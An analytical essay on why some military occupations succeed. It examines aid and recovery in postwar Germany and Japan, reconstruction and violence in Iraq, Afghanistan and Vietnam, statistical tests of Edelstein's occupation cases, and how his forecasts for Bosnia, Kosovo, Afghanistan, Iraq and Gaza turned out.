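In June 1948 the Western powers replaced Germany's almost worthless currency with the Deutsche Mark. Each person could exchange 60 old marks one for one, but savers lost more than 90 percent of the face value of their deposits. German officials lifted many price controls at the same time. Shopkeepers brought out goods they had been hoarding, and industrial output rose from about half its 1936 level in June to more than three quarters by December.

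Many Germans did not feel better off at first. Prices jumped, and in November about nine million workers stopped work for a day in protest. Unemployment reached roughly two million in early 1950.

The Marshall Plan, the American programme for European recovery, supplied $1.4 billion, about a third of all the aid to Germany. Food made up 46 percent of the goods delivered by June 1951. Another 40 percent was industrial materials, mostly cotton, and only about 2.5 percent was machinery and vehicles.

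Japan had severe inflation until 1949, when the United States sent a Detroit banker, Joseph Dodge, to stop it. Under his programme, known as the Dodge Line, the government balanced its budget, cut subsidies and loans to industry, and fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar. Inflation ended, but a slump followed. The national railways alone dismissed almost 100,000 workers. Marcum treats the programme as one of the burdensome demands that the Americans imposed despite resistance from Japanese politicians.

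Japan's boom began with the Korean War in June 1950. According to Dower, American military orders brought Japan about $2.3 billion by the end of 1953, more than all the aid it had received during the occupation.

### What the two countries already had

Germany and Japan had skilled workers and industrial economies long before the Americans arrived, and the war had destroyed less of their industry than their ruined cities suggested. Serafino and colleagues quote historians who estimate that industrial capacity in western Germany in 1945 was not much below its 1936 level. Japan's steel and electricity industries had more capacity after the war than before it. Only $1.4 million of American aid to Japan, or 0.07 percent, went to rebuilding factories.

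On this evidence, the recovery depended mostly on existing industry. That does not explain when the recovery came, though, because many of the same factories had stood idle or half idle since 1945. Broken railways and power stations, malnourished workers and an unreliable currency had held production back. Food, cotton and a sound currency could therefore have a large effect for a modest sum. The same sum would achieve much less in a country with few factories and engineers.

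### What growth can explain

Economic growth cannot explain why the Germans and Japanese did not resist in the first years of occupation. In 1940, American income per head was a third higher than Germany's and about two and a half times Japan's. By 1946, it was more than four times Germany's and more than six times Japan's. It was still almost four and a half times Japan's in 1952, when the occupation of Japan ended.

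German confidence in American rebuilding efforts had already improved by January 1948, before any Marshall aid arrived and five months before the new currency. The economic recovery itself therefore cannot explain the improvement, though the promise of recovery may.

Economic growth may better explain why the new political systems lasted. In 1951 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked West Germans when in the twentieth century their country had been best off. About 2 percent named the present, while roughly 40 percent chose the prewar Nazi years. By 1963 more than 60 percent named the present.

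The Japanese Communist Party won 35 seats in the lower house in January 1949 and none in October 1952. Prosperity may have reduced its vote, but so may its turn to violence, and the Americans had also purged its leaders.

If growth did build support for the new order, most of that support came after the occupations ended. It would help explain why the results lasted, which counts towards success by Edelstein's standard, but it could not have given the occupiers the years of calm they needed at the start.

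### What the United States spent in Iraq and Afghanistan

In Iraq, reconstruction was the Americans' top priority from the start. An updated *U.S. Occupation Assistance* (Serafino, Tarnoff and Nanto, 2008) lists $35.7 billion in aid for fiscal years 2003 to 2006, including $15.5 billion for Iraqi security forces. That was nearly $1,400 for each of Iraq's 26 million inhabitants. Japan had received about $200 per person over seven years, in 2005 prices.

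Iraq had little need for emergency food, but its infrastructure had decayed for years before the invasion. By mid-April 2003 Baghdad had only a fifth of its prewar electricity supply, and insurgents later sabotaged repairs. The occupiers of Iraq hoped that rebuilding would help produce order, whereas those in Germany and Japan already had order when they began to rebuild.

Congress created a special inspector general for each country. The inspector for Iraq reported in 2013 that the United States had spent about $60 billion rebuilding the country, including its army and police, and estimated that at least $8 billion was wasted. Record-keeping was poor from the beginning. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) cites the inspector's finding that the first occupation authority tracked roughly $20 billion on an Excel spreadsheet.

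Spending in Afghanistan reached about $145 billion by 2021, more than half of it on security forces. In 2018 the inspector examined $3.88 billion in "stabilization" programmes meant to win support for the government in contested districts. *The impact of development aid on organised violence* (Zürcher 2020) quotes the verdict that this money "often exacerbated conflicts, enabled corruption, and bolstered support for insurgents". The Americans had overestimated the Afghan government, concentrated on the most dangerous districts, and spent too much too quickly to check the results.

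Some local projects may have worked well despite waste on this scale. To find out, researchers need to compare places within a country.

### Small projects in Iraq

Berman, Shapiro and Felter studied a fund that let American commanders pay for local projects such as rubbish collection. They think such projects reduce violence by making residents more likely to tell the government's soldiers what they know. Residents often know who the insurgents are, and they have more to gain from the government staying in control if it provides something they value.

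Researchers compared reconstruction spending in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008 with about 169,000 recorded attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces. Districts with more spending had more attacks, because commanders spent more where violence was already high. The researchers therefore checked whether attacks in a district fell when spending there rose, after allowing for existing trends.

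The reconstruction spending studied, about 10 percent of the American total in Iraq, showed no benefit from 2004 to 2006. In 2007 and 2008, each additional dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, compared with an average of 58.6 over the whole period. Projects costing $50,000 or less were several times more effective per dollar than larger ones. The rest of American reconstruction spending in Iraq did not reduce violence.

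In early 2007 American troops began moving out of large bases and into neighbourhoods, where they could learn what people wanted. Berman and colleagues think this is why the projects began to work. More troops also arrived that year, which might have reduced attacks on its own, but the result held when the researchers left out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went.

Fewer attacks do not necessarily mean more loyalty. The researchers acknowledge that projects might also reduce attacks by providing jobs, easing grievances or buying off local leaders. But they found that districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks, which makes the jobs explanation less likely.

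### Later tests

The team narrowed its Iraqi finding in 2013. When it added a measure of troop numbers, Zürcher reports, small projects reduced violence only when combined with larger numbers of troops. Berman, Felter and colleagues warned in *Effective aid in conflict zones* (2013) that large sums of aid may encourage corruption and violence.

Tests of the same fund in Afghanistan gave mixed results. Tiffany Chou and Travers Child each found no effect. Greg Adams found that projects under $50,000 reduced violence and larger ones increased it. Renard Sexton found that spending reduced violence in districts the government and its allies controlled but increased it in contested ones, where insurgents could attack the projects. He also found no sign that spending led to more military operations, although one would expect more if it were buying useful information.

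An Afghan village programme offers a stronger test because researchers chose the recipients at random. They selected 50 villages in each of ten districts and gave 25 of them grants averaging about $30,000 for projects that residents chose. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov found that the grants improved security in the long run, but only in areas that were already fairly secure.

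Zürcher reviewed 34 findings on aid and violence in conflict zones. Aid increased violence in fourteen, had no effect in eight, reduced it in seven and had mixed effects in five. He concludes that aid in such places is more likely to cause violence than to prevent it. But this count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and more than half the cases come from Iraq or Afghanistan. An OECD publication describes a broader review of 315 evaluations, from Afghanistan, Mali and South Sudan, in which aid also fell short of its aims for stability.

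These results are reasonably consistent if projects strengthen control that an occupier already has. Where that control is weak, insurgents can destroy a new clinic or fund themselves by taxing the contractor.

### Bombing and civic programmes in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, American forces supported the South Vietnamese government against the Viet Cong, who were communist insurgents. The war allows a comparison between force and efforts to win people over, although it was not an occupation. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) makes use of rounding in the scores the Americans used to choose bombing targets. A computer turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but the first was rounded to 2 and the second to 3,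 and planes were more likely to bomb the first.

A comparison of hamlets on either side of the cutoffs showed that bombing backfired. Moving from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, from a typical level of 38 percent. Bombing also undid some of what civic programmes were supposed to achieve, making the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes and reducing access to primary school by 16 points.

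Dell and Querubin then compared hamlets near the boundary between two military regions. To the north, the US Marines stationed men in villages and ran development programmes. To the south, the Army relied more on firepower and raids. Hamlets on the Marines' side had better schooling and health care, and the Viet Cong attacked them less often. In a survey covering a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans, though only about a quarter of all respondents said so.

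However, the Viet Cong's political network was about equally active on both sides of the boundary. The Marines' approach seems to have reduced the fighting and improved opinions without breaking up the insurgents' organisation.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of the development programmes from those of the Marines' presence in the villages or their more limited use of firepower. Dell and Querubin also caution that it does not show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

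## What the case comparisons can prove

Dell and Querubin compared nearly identical hamlets in Vietnam, but nobody has made such a close comparison between whole occupations. The argument that need, a shared threat and a believable promise make occupations succeed rests mainly on twenty-four cases that Edelstein selected and coded himself. The pattern in those cases is striking, but several explanations fit it.

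### Whether the pattern could be luck

Six of the seven occupations with a shared external threat succeeded, compared with one of the seventeen without. Edelstein says in a note that ideally he would have run a chi-squared test, the usual check on tables like this, but he had too few cases. The test uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when we would expect fewer than about five cases in a cell of the table by chance, and here we would expect only about two successes among the seven occupations with a shared threat.

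Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting every possibility. It works like writing the twenty-four outcomes on cards, seven of them successes, then shuffling the cards and dealing seven to the occupations that had a shared threat. Of the 346,104 possible sets of seven cards, 119 contain exactly six successes (seven ways to leave out one success, times seventeen failures to take its place), and one contains all seven. If threats had nothing to do with outcomes, a result this strong would occur in 120 of the 346,104 deals, or about one in 2,900. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.0003. It is one-sided, meaning it counts only results that favour the hypothesis.

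Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even if we change a doubtful coding. The p-value rises only to 0.003 if North Koreans are coded as not sharing the Soviet Union's fears, and it is 0.001 if mixed results count as successes.

### One war and largely one occupier

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a pattern at least this strong, but it does not identify the cause. The table applies the same test to other features of the twenty-four cases.

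| Feature of the occupation | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent withdrawal | 6 of 6 | 1 of 18 | 0.00005 |
| Shared external threat | 6 of 7 | 1 of 17 | 0.0003 |
| Began in 1943–45 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 16 | 0.001 |
| Promise to leave at least partly credible | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.002 |
| Population needed help | 5 of 7 | 2 of 17 | 0.009 |

The starting date predicts an occupation's outcome nearly as well as a shared threat does, because the two features apply to almost the same cases. All seven occupations with a shared threat began in 1943–45. The only other occupation on the list that began in those years, the Soviet one in eastern Austria, failed.

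To separate the effect of the threat from that of the date, we would have to compare occupations within those years, and only one of the eight lacked the threat. Two of the eight fell short of full success, so even if the threat made no difference, the occupation without it would have had a two-in-eight chance of being one of them, which gives a p-value of 0.25. If South Korea had been a full success, the p-value would have been 0.125, the lowest possible with these eight cases, so no set of outcomes could have been convincing.

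The occupations of eastern and western Austria took place in the same country over the same ten years, but they differed in more than the threat. The east had a different occupier, which extracted reparations, and Edelstein rates its promise to leave as not credible. Any of these differences could explain why the eastern occupation failed.

The card game also works only if each outcome is a separate piece of evidence. The seven occupations with a shared threat all resulted from the Second World War, and the United States took part in six of them. The Ryukyus belonged to Japan, and much the same allies ran Italy, western Austria and West Germany. If we counted all seven as a single success, the p-value would be 2 in 18, or 0.11. Counting them as one is too harsh, since the occupations of Italy and Korea were very different, but the evidence is weaker than seven independent cases would be.

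American skill or wealth alone can't explain the cluster. The United States took part in six earlier occupations on the list, from Cuba in 1898 to the Rhineland in 1918, and all six failed. The Soviet threat is one possible explanation for what had changed by 1943–45. Others are the completeness of the victory, the training of the occupiers and the value of the territory. Edelstein notes that occupations have failed most often in places of doubtful strategic importance, where great powers lose patience. Germany and Japan would have been worth holding even without a Soviet threat.

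### Conditions that arrive together

The next table shows how many occupations fully succeeded under each combination of threat and promise.

| | Promise at least partly credible | Promise not credible |
|---|---|---|
| Shared external threat | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| No shared external threat | 1 of 6 | 0 of 11 |

Among occupations whose promise was at least partly credible, the threat still seems to make a large difference (p = 0.008). But the six successes with a threat all date from the end of the Second World War, while five of the six cases without one date from the aftermath of the First: Istanbul, the Rhineland, Iraq, Palestine and the Saar. The comparison is therefore almost entirely between the settlements of the two world wars, which differed in many ways. For instance, Germany signed the 1918 armistice while its army was still on foreign soil, but in 1945 it surrendered unconditionally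 with enemy troops in Berlin.

We know even less about whether a credible promise matters when there is a shared threat. South Korea is the only occupation that had the threat without the promise, and its result was mixed.

Adding the need for help does not solve the problem. Edelstein codes France after 1815 and the Rhineland after 1918 the same way on all three conditions: the people needed help, they faced no shared threat, and the promise to leave was credible. Yet the occupation of France succeeded and the occupation of the Rhineland failed, so no weighting of the three conditions, as coded, can account for both results. He attributes the failure in the Rhineland to the occupiers' disagreement about their goals, which is a fourth factor.

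### One coder who knew the endings

Edelstein judged both the conditions and the outcome of each occupation, and he already knew how it had ended. A few random mistakes would not matter much, but it would matter if he consistently found shared threats in the successes and overlooked them in the failures.

Two of the failures, Iraq and the Rhineland, show how this could happen. Turkey claimed the province of Mosul, in northern Iraq, until 1926, and Britain and the Iraqi government both wanted to keep it. In 1918 and 1919 many Germans feared a Bolshevik revolution backed by Russia, and so did the Allies. Edelstein codes the threat in Iraq as internal and finds none in the Rhineland. Both decisions are defensible, since Iraq's internal divisions were serious and no Russian army stood near the Rhine. But a scholar who read only documents from the time might have coded both as shared external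 threats. Six of nine occupations with such a threat would then have succeeded, against one of fifteen without, and the p-value would be about 0.004. The pattern would remain, but with two more exceptions.

The result depends more on whose verdicts of success are used. Twenty of the twenty-four cases also appear on Marcum's list, which leaves out the other four because they did not follow wars between states. For those twenty, the p-value for the link between a shared threat and success is 0.001 with Edelstein's verdicts. It is 0.06 with Marcum's, because he counts four more occupations as successes (Cuba, Iraq, the Saar and eastern Austria), none of which had a shared threat on Edelstein's coding.

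Using Marcum's verdicts, the starting date predicts success better than the threat does. Seven of the eight occupations that began in 1943–45 succeeded, compared with four of the other twelve (p = 0.025). The two scholars mostly agree about what happened in these places, so their different definitions of success are enough to determine which explanation looks better.

### When success produces the conditions

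Edelstein concedes that his conditions are effects of success as well as causes, and this is true of all three. As an occupation goes well, people become more likely to think they need it, to see the same enemies as the occupier and to believe its promises.

This problem is worst for contingent withdrawal, which has the lowest p-value in the first table. If people resist from the start, an occupier using this method never reaches the first handover of power, and a historian may find no sign that the occupier planned to withdraw this way. Because contingent withdrawal can go ahead only when things are going well, it will appear mostly in successful occupations.

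The threat is less vulnerable to this objection, because the Soviet army was in central Europe regardless of how well the Americans governed Bavaria. But the occupiers' actions affected how dangerous the Soviet Union seemed. It blockaded Berlin after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, a step towards a separate West German state. So the fear that made Berliners fond of the Americans came partly from the Americans' own actions.

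Researchers can reduce the problem by recording each condition at the start of an occupation, before anyone knows how it is going. Marcum does this for the occupier's aims and strategy, but he counts an insurgency if it occurred at any time, so he cannot rule out that the failure came before the insurgency.

### Territories that nobody needed to occupy

A victor that trusts the loser to keep a treaty can sign one and withdraw. Marcum agrees with Edelstein that occupations are hard cases, since states impose them where they doubt that the other side will comply. The defeated countries that would have been easiest to manage may therefore never appear on either list.

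This means the success rates on the two lists are a poor guide to how an occupation would go in a country picked at random. It may also distort comparisons between occupations. If a great power will take on a very difficult country only when a rival threatens it, the occupations with a threat would include more of the difficult countries, and the figures would understate how much a threat helps. If great powers hold on to rich, well-organised countries because rivals want them too, the figures would overstate it.

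Statisticians often handle such problems with a two-stage model, which first estimates which countries get occupied and then how those occupations turn out. Marcum rejected this approach because many of his factors, such as the occupier's strategy, exist only once an occupation has begun. They would predict perfectly which countries get occupied, and the calculation would probably break down. He instead builds the selection of hard cases into his theory, which is reasonable but does not correct the estimates.

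### What a larger sample repairs

Marcum studies 134 finished occupations, which eases the shortage of cases. Of the 54 successes, 34 began outside 1943–45. He also calculates his margins of error without treating occupations from the same war and country as fully separate evidence, since they may resemble one another.

Marcum's list, unlike Edelstein's, also includes a good number of occupations from 1943–45 in which occupier and occupied probably did not fear the same enemy. The Soviet Union began nine occupations in 1944 and 1945, and Marcum counts eight as successes. Many Hungarians and Romanians had more reason to fear the Soviet army than any outside power. Poland is less clear, because many Poles worried that Germany would one day want its lost eastern lands back. Edelstein coded only two of the nine, finding a shared threat in North Korea but not in eastern Austria. The Soviet Union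 relied heavily on force in several of the other seven, but they suggest that a victor of the Second World War could often get what it wanted without a common enemy.

The cluster persists in the larger sample. Twenty of the twenty-six occupations that began in 1943–45 succeeded (77 percent), compared with 34 of the other 108 (31 percent). Three of the six failures were German occupations that collapsed with the Nazi state, so the winning side's record was even better.

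Marcum can't test Edelstein's argument directly, though. He didn't measure whether the occupied people needed help or believed the occupier's promise to leave, and his measure of threat covers only the occupier's fears. His closest measure of whether the promise was believable is whether allies shared in governing, which Edelstein thinks can make withdrawal more believable. Occupations with such partners did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

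His basic model also has thirteen explanatory factors and only fifty-four successes, about four for each factor. Statisticians usually like to have at least ten. With so few, a result can depend on which other factors are in the model, as one of Marcum's findings illustrates. Occupiers of a different race or religion from the population appeared to do worse. When he looked at race and religion separately, neither result was significant. The combined result also stopped being significant when he removed the measure of whether the occupier was a democracy. He concluded that democracies had occupied more places with unfamiliar cultures. Results that he did not check this way could also depend on which factors are in the model.

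### Looking inside a single occupation

Marcum also tries to get more evidence out of one case. He divides the American occupation of Japan into three episodes, in which the Americans wanted a new constitution, economic stabilisation and rearmament respectively. He follows the exchanges between American officials and Japanese politicians in each episode to see who gave way and when. He chose Japan as a hard test for his theory, because fear of communism should have made the two sides cooperate without much pressure.

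This method can show things that a count cannot. For example, if Japanese ministers changed their position two days after an American demand, pressure is a better explanation than a sudden change of heart. Marcum treats it as an advantage that the American strategy stayed the same in all three episodes, but this means they can't show what would have happened under a different strategy. He acknowledges that the episodes are not independent of one another. He also knew the outcome before he began, since hardly anyone disputes that the occupation succeeded.

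### Evidence that would separate the conditions

The most useful new cases would be occupations that began in other decades and had a shared threat, especially ones where people did not believe the promise to leave. *Concluding Conquest* is a place to look for them, since it covers forty-two occupations from 1945 to 2014 and records thirty-two variables. But it was designed to explain why occupations end, and it has far too few cases to test all the variables together.

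Another approach is to look for moments when one condition changed suddenly and the others did not. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 made the communist threat much more vivid to people in Japan within days, while the American promise to leave did not change. Surveys taken before and after the invasion by pollsters independent of the occupier could show whether fear made people more willing to accept foreign troops. The surveys would have to be close together, because American military orders soon began to bring money into Japan as well.

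Accidental boundaries also offer promising comparisons. In the spring of 1945 American and British troops overran parts of the zone that the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union, and held them for about two months before handing them over. Neighbouring towns on either side of the line where those troops stopped had been through the same war and later came under the same rulers, but they had different first occupiers. Comparing them could show whether even a short Western occupation had lasting effects, though not which feature of the occupation was responsible.

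Comparisons across such boundaries can mislead. In their study of Vichy France, Ferwerda and Miller found a difference in sabotage between the two sides, but it largely disappeared once Kocher and Monteiro accounted for railways. Anyone using the 1945 line would likewise need to check for differences in factories, roads and earlier voting.

Finally, several people could code the conditions independently, using only documents from an occupation's first year. This would be difficult for Japan or West Germany, because coders would already know the outcome, but easier for Ili or the Saar, and easiest for an occupation that is not yet over. Edelstein published his codes for Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq in 2004, while all four occupations were still under way, so their eventual outcomes could not have influenced him.

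## Occupations since 1995 as a test of the conditions

The four occupations whose outcomes Edelstein left open in 2004 were NATO's in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and the American and British one in Iraq. We now know most of those outcomes, so these cases can test his argument in a way that the original twenty-four can't.

Lawyers would dispute whether all four were occupations, since the governments in Sarajevo and Kabul agreed to the foreign troops. Edelstein calls Bosnia and Afghanistan "de facto" occupations.

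### What Edelstein predicted

| Occupation | Help needed? | Threat | Promise to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, from 1995 | Partly | External and internal | Credible |
| Kosovo, from 1999 | Partly | External and internal | Credible |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | Partly | Internal | Partly credible |
| Iraq, from 2003 | Partly | External and internal | Not credible |

He wrote that occupations facing both kinds of threat were more likely to fail. This was an extrapolation, because none of his twenty-four finished cases had both. He had in mind groups with ethnic kin across the border, such as the many Bosnian Serbs who wanted to join Serbia.

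He was more definite about Iraq, which he thought was heading for failure on all three conditions. He made no forecast for Afghanistan, but nearly all the completed occupations he studied that faced an internal threat had failed, so his argument implies that that occupation would probably fail too.

The forecast for Iraq was the easiest to make, because by the summer of 2004 American troops had already fought a Sunni insurgency in Fallujah and a Shia militia in the south. Expecting failure in Bosnia was bolder, because it had been at peace for more than eight years.

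### Bosnia and Kosovo

The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in late 1995, and NATO sent up to 60,000 troops to enforce it. They were supposed to leave after twelve months. Edelstein quotes the scholar Jane Sharp, who reported that this schedule encouraged the former enemies "to prepare for the next battle".

NATO missed the deadline. It replaced the first force with a smaller one in December 1996, set a new deadline of June 1998, and set no deadlines after that. The European Union took over in December 2004, according to Federalna's *Sjednica Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the UN Security Council unanimously authorised the EU force and the remaining NATO presence for another year, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026).

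Fighting did not resume. Missing the deadline probably helped, because anyone planning to fight once the troops left no longer had a departure date to wait for. It also caused little resentment among the Bosniaks, the largest group, who had suffered most in the war and wanted the troops to stay. Edelstein assumes that people want the occupier to leave and will be more patient if they believe it will, but in Bosnia, leaving by the promised date would have alarmed much of the population.

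The country still depends on foreign supervision. A foreign official called the High Representative can impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. In 2025 a Bosnian court barred the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik from office for six years for defying the High Representative's decisions. Christian Schmidt, who held the post, resigned in June 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, and an American diplomat is temporarily filling it, according to Hina's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). Bosnia held peaceful elections that October, but Britain's representative told the Security Council that politicians were still obstructing the state's institutions.

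NATO troops entered Kosovo in June 1999, after a bombing campaign forced Serbia to withdraw its forces. About nine in ten people there were ethnic Albanians, who feared Serbia's return and welcomed the troops. The Serb minority feared the Albanians, and in March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serb communities. Nineteen people died in the riots.

Kosovo declared independence in 2008. More than a hundred countries recognise it, but Serbia does not. In September 2023 armed Serbs killed a policeman in the north, and NATO sent reinforcements. NATO still had more than 4,000 soldiers in Kosovo in 2025, and the EU has extended the mandate of its police and justice mission to June 2027.

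Edelstein listed two aims for Kosovo: preventing further conflict, especially conflict involving Albania or Macedonia, and managing the move to self-determination. Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian government for several months in 2001, but no wider war followed, and Kosovo now governs itself.

### Afghanistan

Edelstein's entry for Afghanistan lists 13,000 American troops, 10,000 other foreign troops, and a weak central government. The number of foreign troops later rose above 130,000, but the government stayed weak.

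For years, most Afghans did not object to the Americans. In a December 2009 poll for ABC, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD, 68 percent of respondents supported the presence of American forces. The Taliban could still fight on with the support of a minority, which fits Edelstein's warning that a small nationalist minority can be enough. They also had a refuge in Pakistan, so the threat was less purely internal than Edelstein had coded it. But the United States treated Pakistan as an ally and never joined the Afghan government in opposing it as a common enemy.

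In February 2020 the United States promised the Taliban that all foreign troops would leave within fourteen months. In return, the Taliban promised to keep terrorist groups from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies, and to begin talks with the Afghan government, which was not a party to the deal. The talks produced no settlement and the Taliban kept attacking Afghan forces, but President Biden went ahead with the withdrawal. In the summer of 2021 many garrisons surrendered with little fighting, often after local negotiations. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, and the last American troops left on 30 August.

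The American special inspector general for Afghanistan judged that the decision to withdraw was the single most important factor in the Afghan army's collapse. Edelstein had warned that a credible withdrawal deadline is likely to be counterproductive. This one was counterproductive because it encouraged the Taliban and gave Afghan soldiers and officials, who would have to live under whoever ruled next, a reason to make deals with the Taliban.

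The occupation of Afghanistan failed by any ordinary standard. The Taliban govern the country again, and al-Qaeda's leader was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him in 2022. The occupation arguably met its narrowest goal, since no attack on the scale of September 2001 has come from Afghanistan since.

### Iraq

Opinion polls measured acceptance more closely in Iraq than in most occupations. At first, many Iraqis were willing to tolerate the troops. In a Gallup poll of Baghdad in the late summer of 2003, 71 percent of respondents said that American and British forces should not leave in the next few months.

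A national poll by Oxford Research International in February 2004 found Iraqis evenly divided on whether the invasion had liberated their country (42 percent) or humiliated it (41 percent). Among Arabs, 48 percent said it had humiliated Iraq, compared with 11 percent of Kurds. In the American zone of Germany in 1946, 30 percent of respondents called the occupation a humiliation. Arab Iraqis seem to have felt more humiliated than Germans, although the two polls asked different questions.

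In the occupation authority's own polls, taken in several Iraqi cities, confidence in the authority then fell from 47 percent in November 2003 to 11 percent in May 2004. By May, 92 percent of respondents regarded the foreign troops as occupiers, and 55 percent said they would feel safer if the troops left at once. The May poll followed the fighting in Fallujah and the publication of photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

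A larger Gallup poll for CNN and *USA Today*, taken mostly before those events, found that about 57 percent of Iraqis wanted the troops to leave immediately, even though 53 percent said they would feel less safe without them. Some people must have given both answers. They chose independence over protection, whereas Edelstein's argument about threats depends on people doing the reverse.

The occupiers formally returned sovereignty on 28 June 2004, but about 150,000 foreign troops stayed. The purge of Baathists had already made enemies for the occupiers, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia groups were fighting a civil war. Violence fell sharply after 2007. In 2008, the American and Iraqi governments agreed that all American troops would leave by the end of 2011. Some American officials later hoped to keep several thousand troops in Iraq, but Iraqi leaders would not give them legal immunity, and the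 troops left on time.

In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew out of the Sunni insurgency, captured Mosul and soon held about a third of Iraq. American forces returned at the Iraqi government's request and helped defeat the group by the end of 2017. While they faced this dangerous common enemy, the two governments cooperated better than at any time during the occupation. In January 2020, with the group largely beaten, Iraq's parliament voted to expel foreign troops after an American drone killed an Iranian general in Baghdad. This fits Edelstein's argument about shared threats, although the American troops had returned by invitation and so were not occupiers.

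The government did not enforce the vote, and about 2,500 Americans stayed. Under an agreement of September 2024, the American-led coalition was to leave most of Iraq within a year and end its remaining mission, run from the Kurdish north, by September 2026. An ordinary security partnership between the American and Iraqi governments was to replace the mission.

### How the predictions did

| Occupation | Implied forecast | Edelstein's standard | Marcum's standard |
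|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | Likely failure | Mixed so far | Unfinished |
| Kosovo | Likely failure | Mixed so far, perhaps a success | Success, if it ended by 2012 |
| Afghanistan | Likely failure | Failure | Failure |
| Iraq | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Marcum himself calls the American occupation of Iraq, which he dates from 2003 to 2008, a failure. The other verdicts come from applying the two scholars' rules to cases they did not score.

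Iraq is the most debatable of the failures. It has held regular elections since 2005, exports a lot of oil and no longer threatens its neighbours. But the United States wanted a pro-Western government and got one in which parties close to Iran hold much of the power. About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died by 2011, and American troops had to return three years later. These problems are more serious than those that led Edelstein to classify the occupation of Cuba as a failure.

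Foreign troops are still in Bosnia and Kosovo, so it is too early for a final verdict by Edelstein's standard. The length of the stay counts against the occupiers, but the burden has been light. The EU force in Bosnia has had only about a thousand soldiers in recent years, and neither mission has faced an insurgency. By Marcum's standard, the verdict depends on when the foreigners stopped governing. They gave up formal supervision of Kosovo in 2012, but Bosnia's High Representative can still overrule elected politicians.

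Two of the four forecasts were therefore right, and two look wrong so far. That record is unimpressive, because predicting that every occupation would fail would have been just as accurate. But Edelstein said only that mixed threats made failure more likely, so two exceptions don't refute him.

His coding of the promise to leave fits the outcomes better than his forecasts do. The two occupations with a credible promise avoided failure, and the other two failed. With two failures among four cases, a match like this would occur by luck one time in six. Oddly, the promises he rated credible are the ones the occupiers haven't kept. Foreign troops have been in Bosnia for thirty-one years and in Kosovo for twenty-seven, whereas the Americans left Iraq, where he rated the promise not credible, after less than nine. He rated the Balkan promises highly because many countries took part in the missions,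 but their participation may have helped for other reasons, such as sharing the cost of a long stay.

For these cases, Edelstein recorded only that an external threat existed, not whether occupier and occupied both feared it. Nearly all Kosovo Albanians shared NATO's fear of Serbia, and so did most Bosniaks. In Iraq the external threat was Iran, where several of the Shia parties that came to power had spent years in exile. Ranking the cases by how many people shared the occupier's fear would put Kosovo first, Bosnia second and the two failures last, which is roughly how they turned out. However, that means recoding the cases after learning how they ended.

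Troop numbers fit the results equally well. By Edelstein's figures, the occupiers had at most about 30 soldiers per thousand inhabitants in Kosovo, 16 in Bosnia and 6 in Iraq, and in 2004 they had about 1 in Afghanistan. Willard-Foster, who stresses deterrence, could cite all four cases as support. The later build-up in Afghanistan raised the figure to between 4 and 5 without defeating the Taliban, but that was still far below the level in the Balkans.

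### Gaza

Russian-held Ukraine can't be used to test the conditions, because Russia does not intend to leave. Gaza is a better case. Edelstein coded the West Bank and Gaza together as a failure, in which the people living there saw no need for Israel's help and shared no threat with it, and Israel made no credible promise to leave.

Israel unilaterally pulled its troops and about 8,000 settlers out of Gaza in 2005. The handover didn't depend on how the Palestinians behaved, so it was close to the opposite of contingent withdrawal. Hamas, an armed Islamist movement, won the Palestinian elections of 2006, seized Gaza the next year and fought several wars with Israel. On 7 October 2023 it led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Some Israelis conclude that leaving was the mistake. Others blame the way Israel left, or the blockade that followed, and a single case can't settle the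 argument.

The war that followed had killed more than 70,000 people in Gaza by the end of 2025, by its health ministry's count, and destroyed most of its buildings. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025. The following month, the UN Security Council endorsed an American plan under which a "Board of Peace" would oversee Gaza's transition, an international force would secure the territory, and Israel would withdraw in stages as Hamas disarmed (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)*, 2025). The Board's authority runs to the end of 2027 unless the Council changes it.

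Little of this had happened by early December 2026. Hamas and other Palestinian factions agreed on 30 July to disarm and hand power to a committee of Palestinian technocrats, but Hamas still has its weapons. The committee's members had not entered Gaza as of August, according to Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026), and at the end of November the American ambassador to the UN was still urging Israel to let them in. Israel has just approved the first foreign troops. Up to 500 personnel are to deploy within 60 days to Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli control, according to Cornwell's *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (2026). Israel says their only task is to disarm Hamas, although their UN mandate also covers borders, aid and police training.

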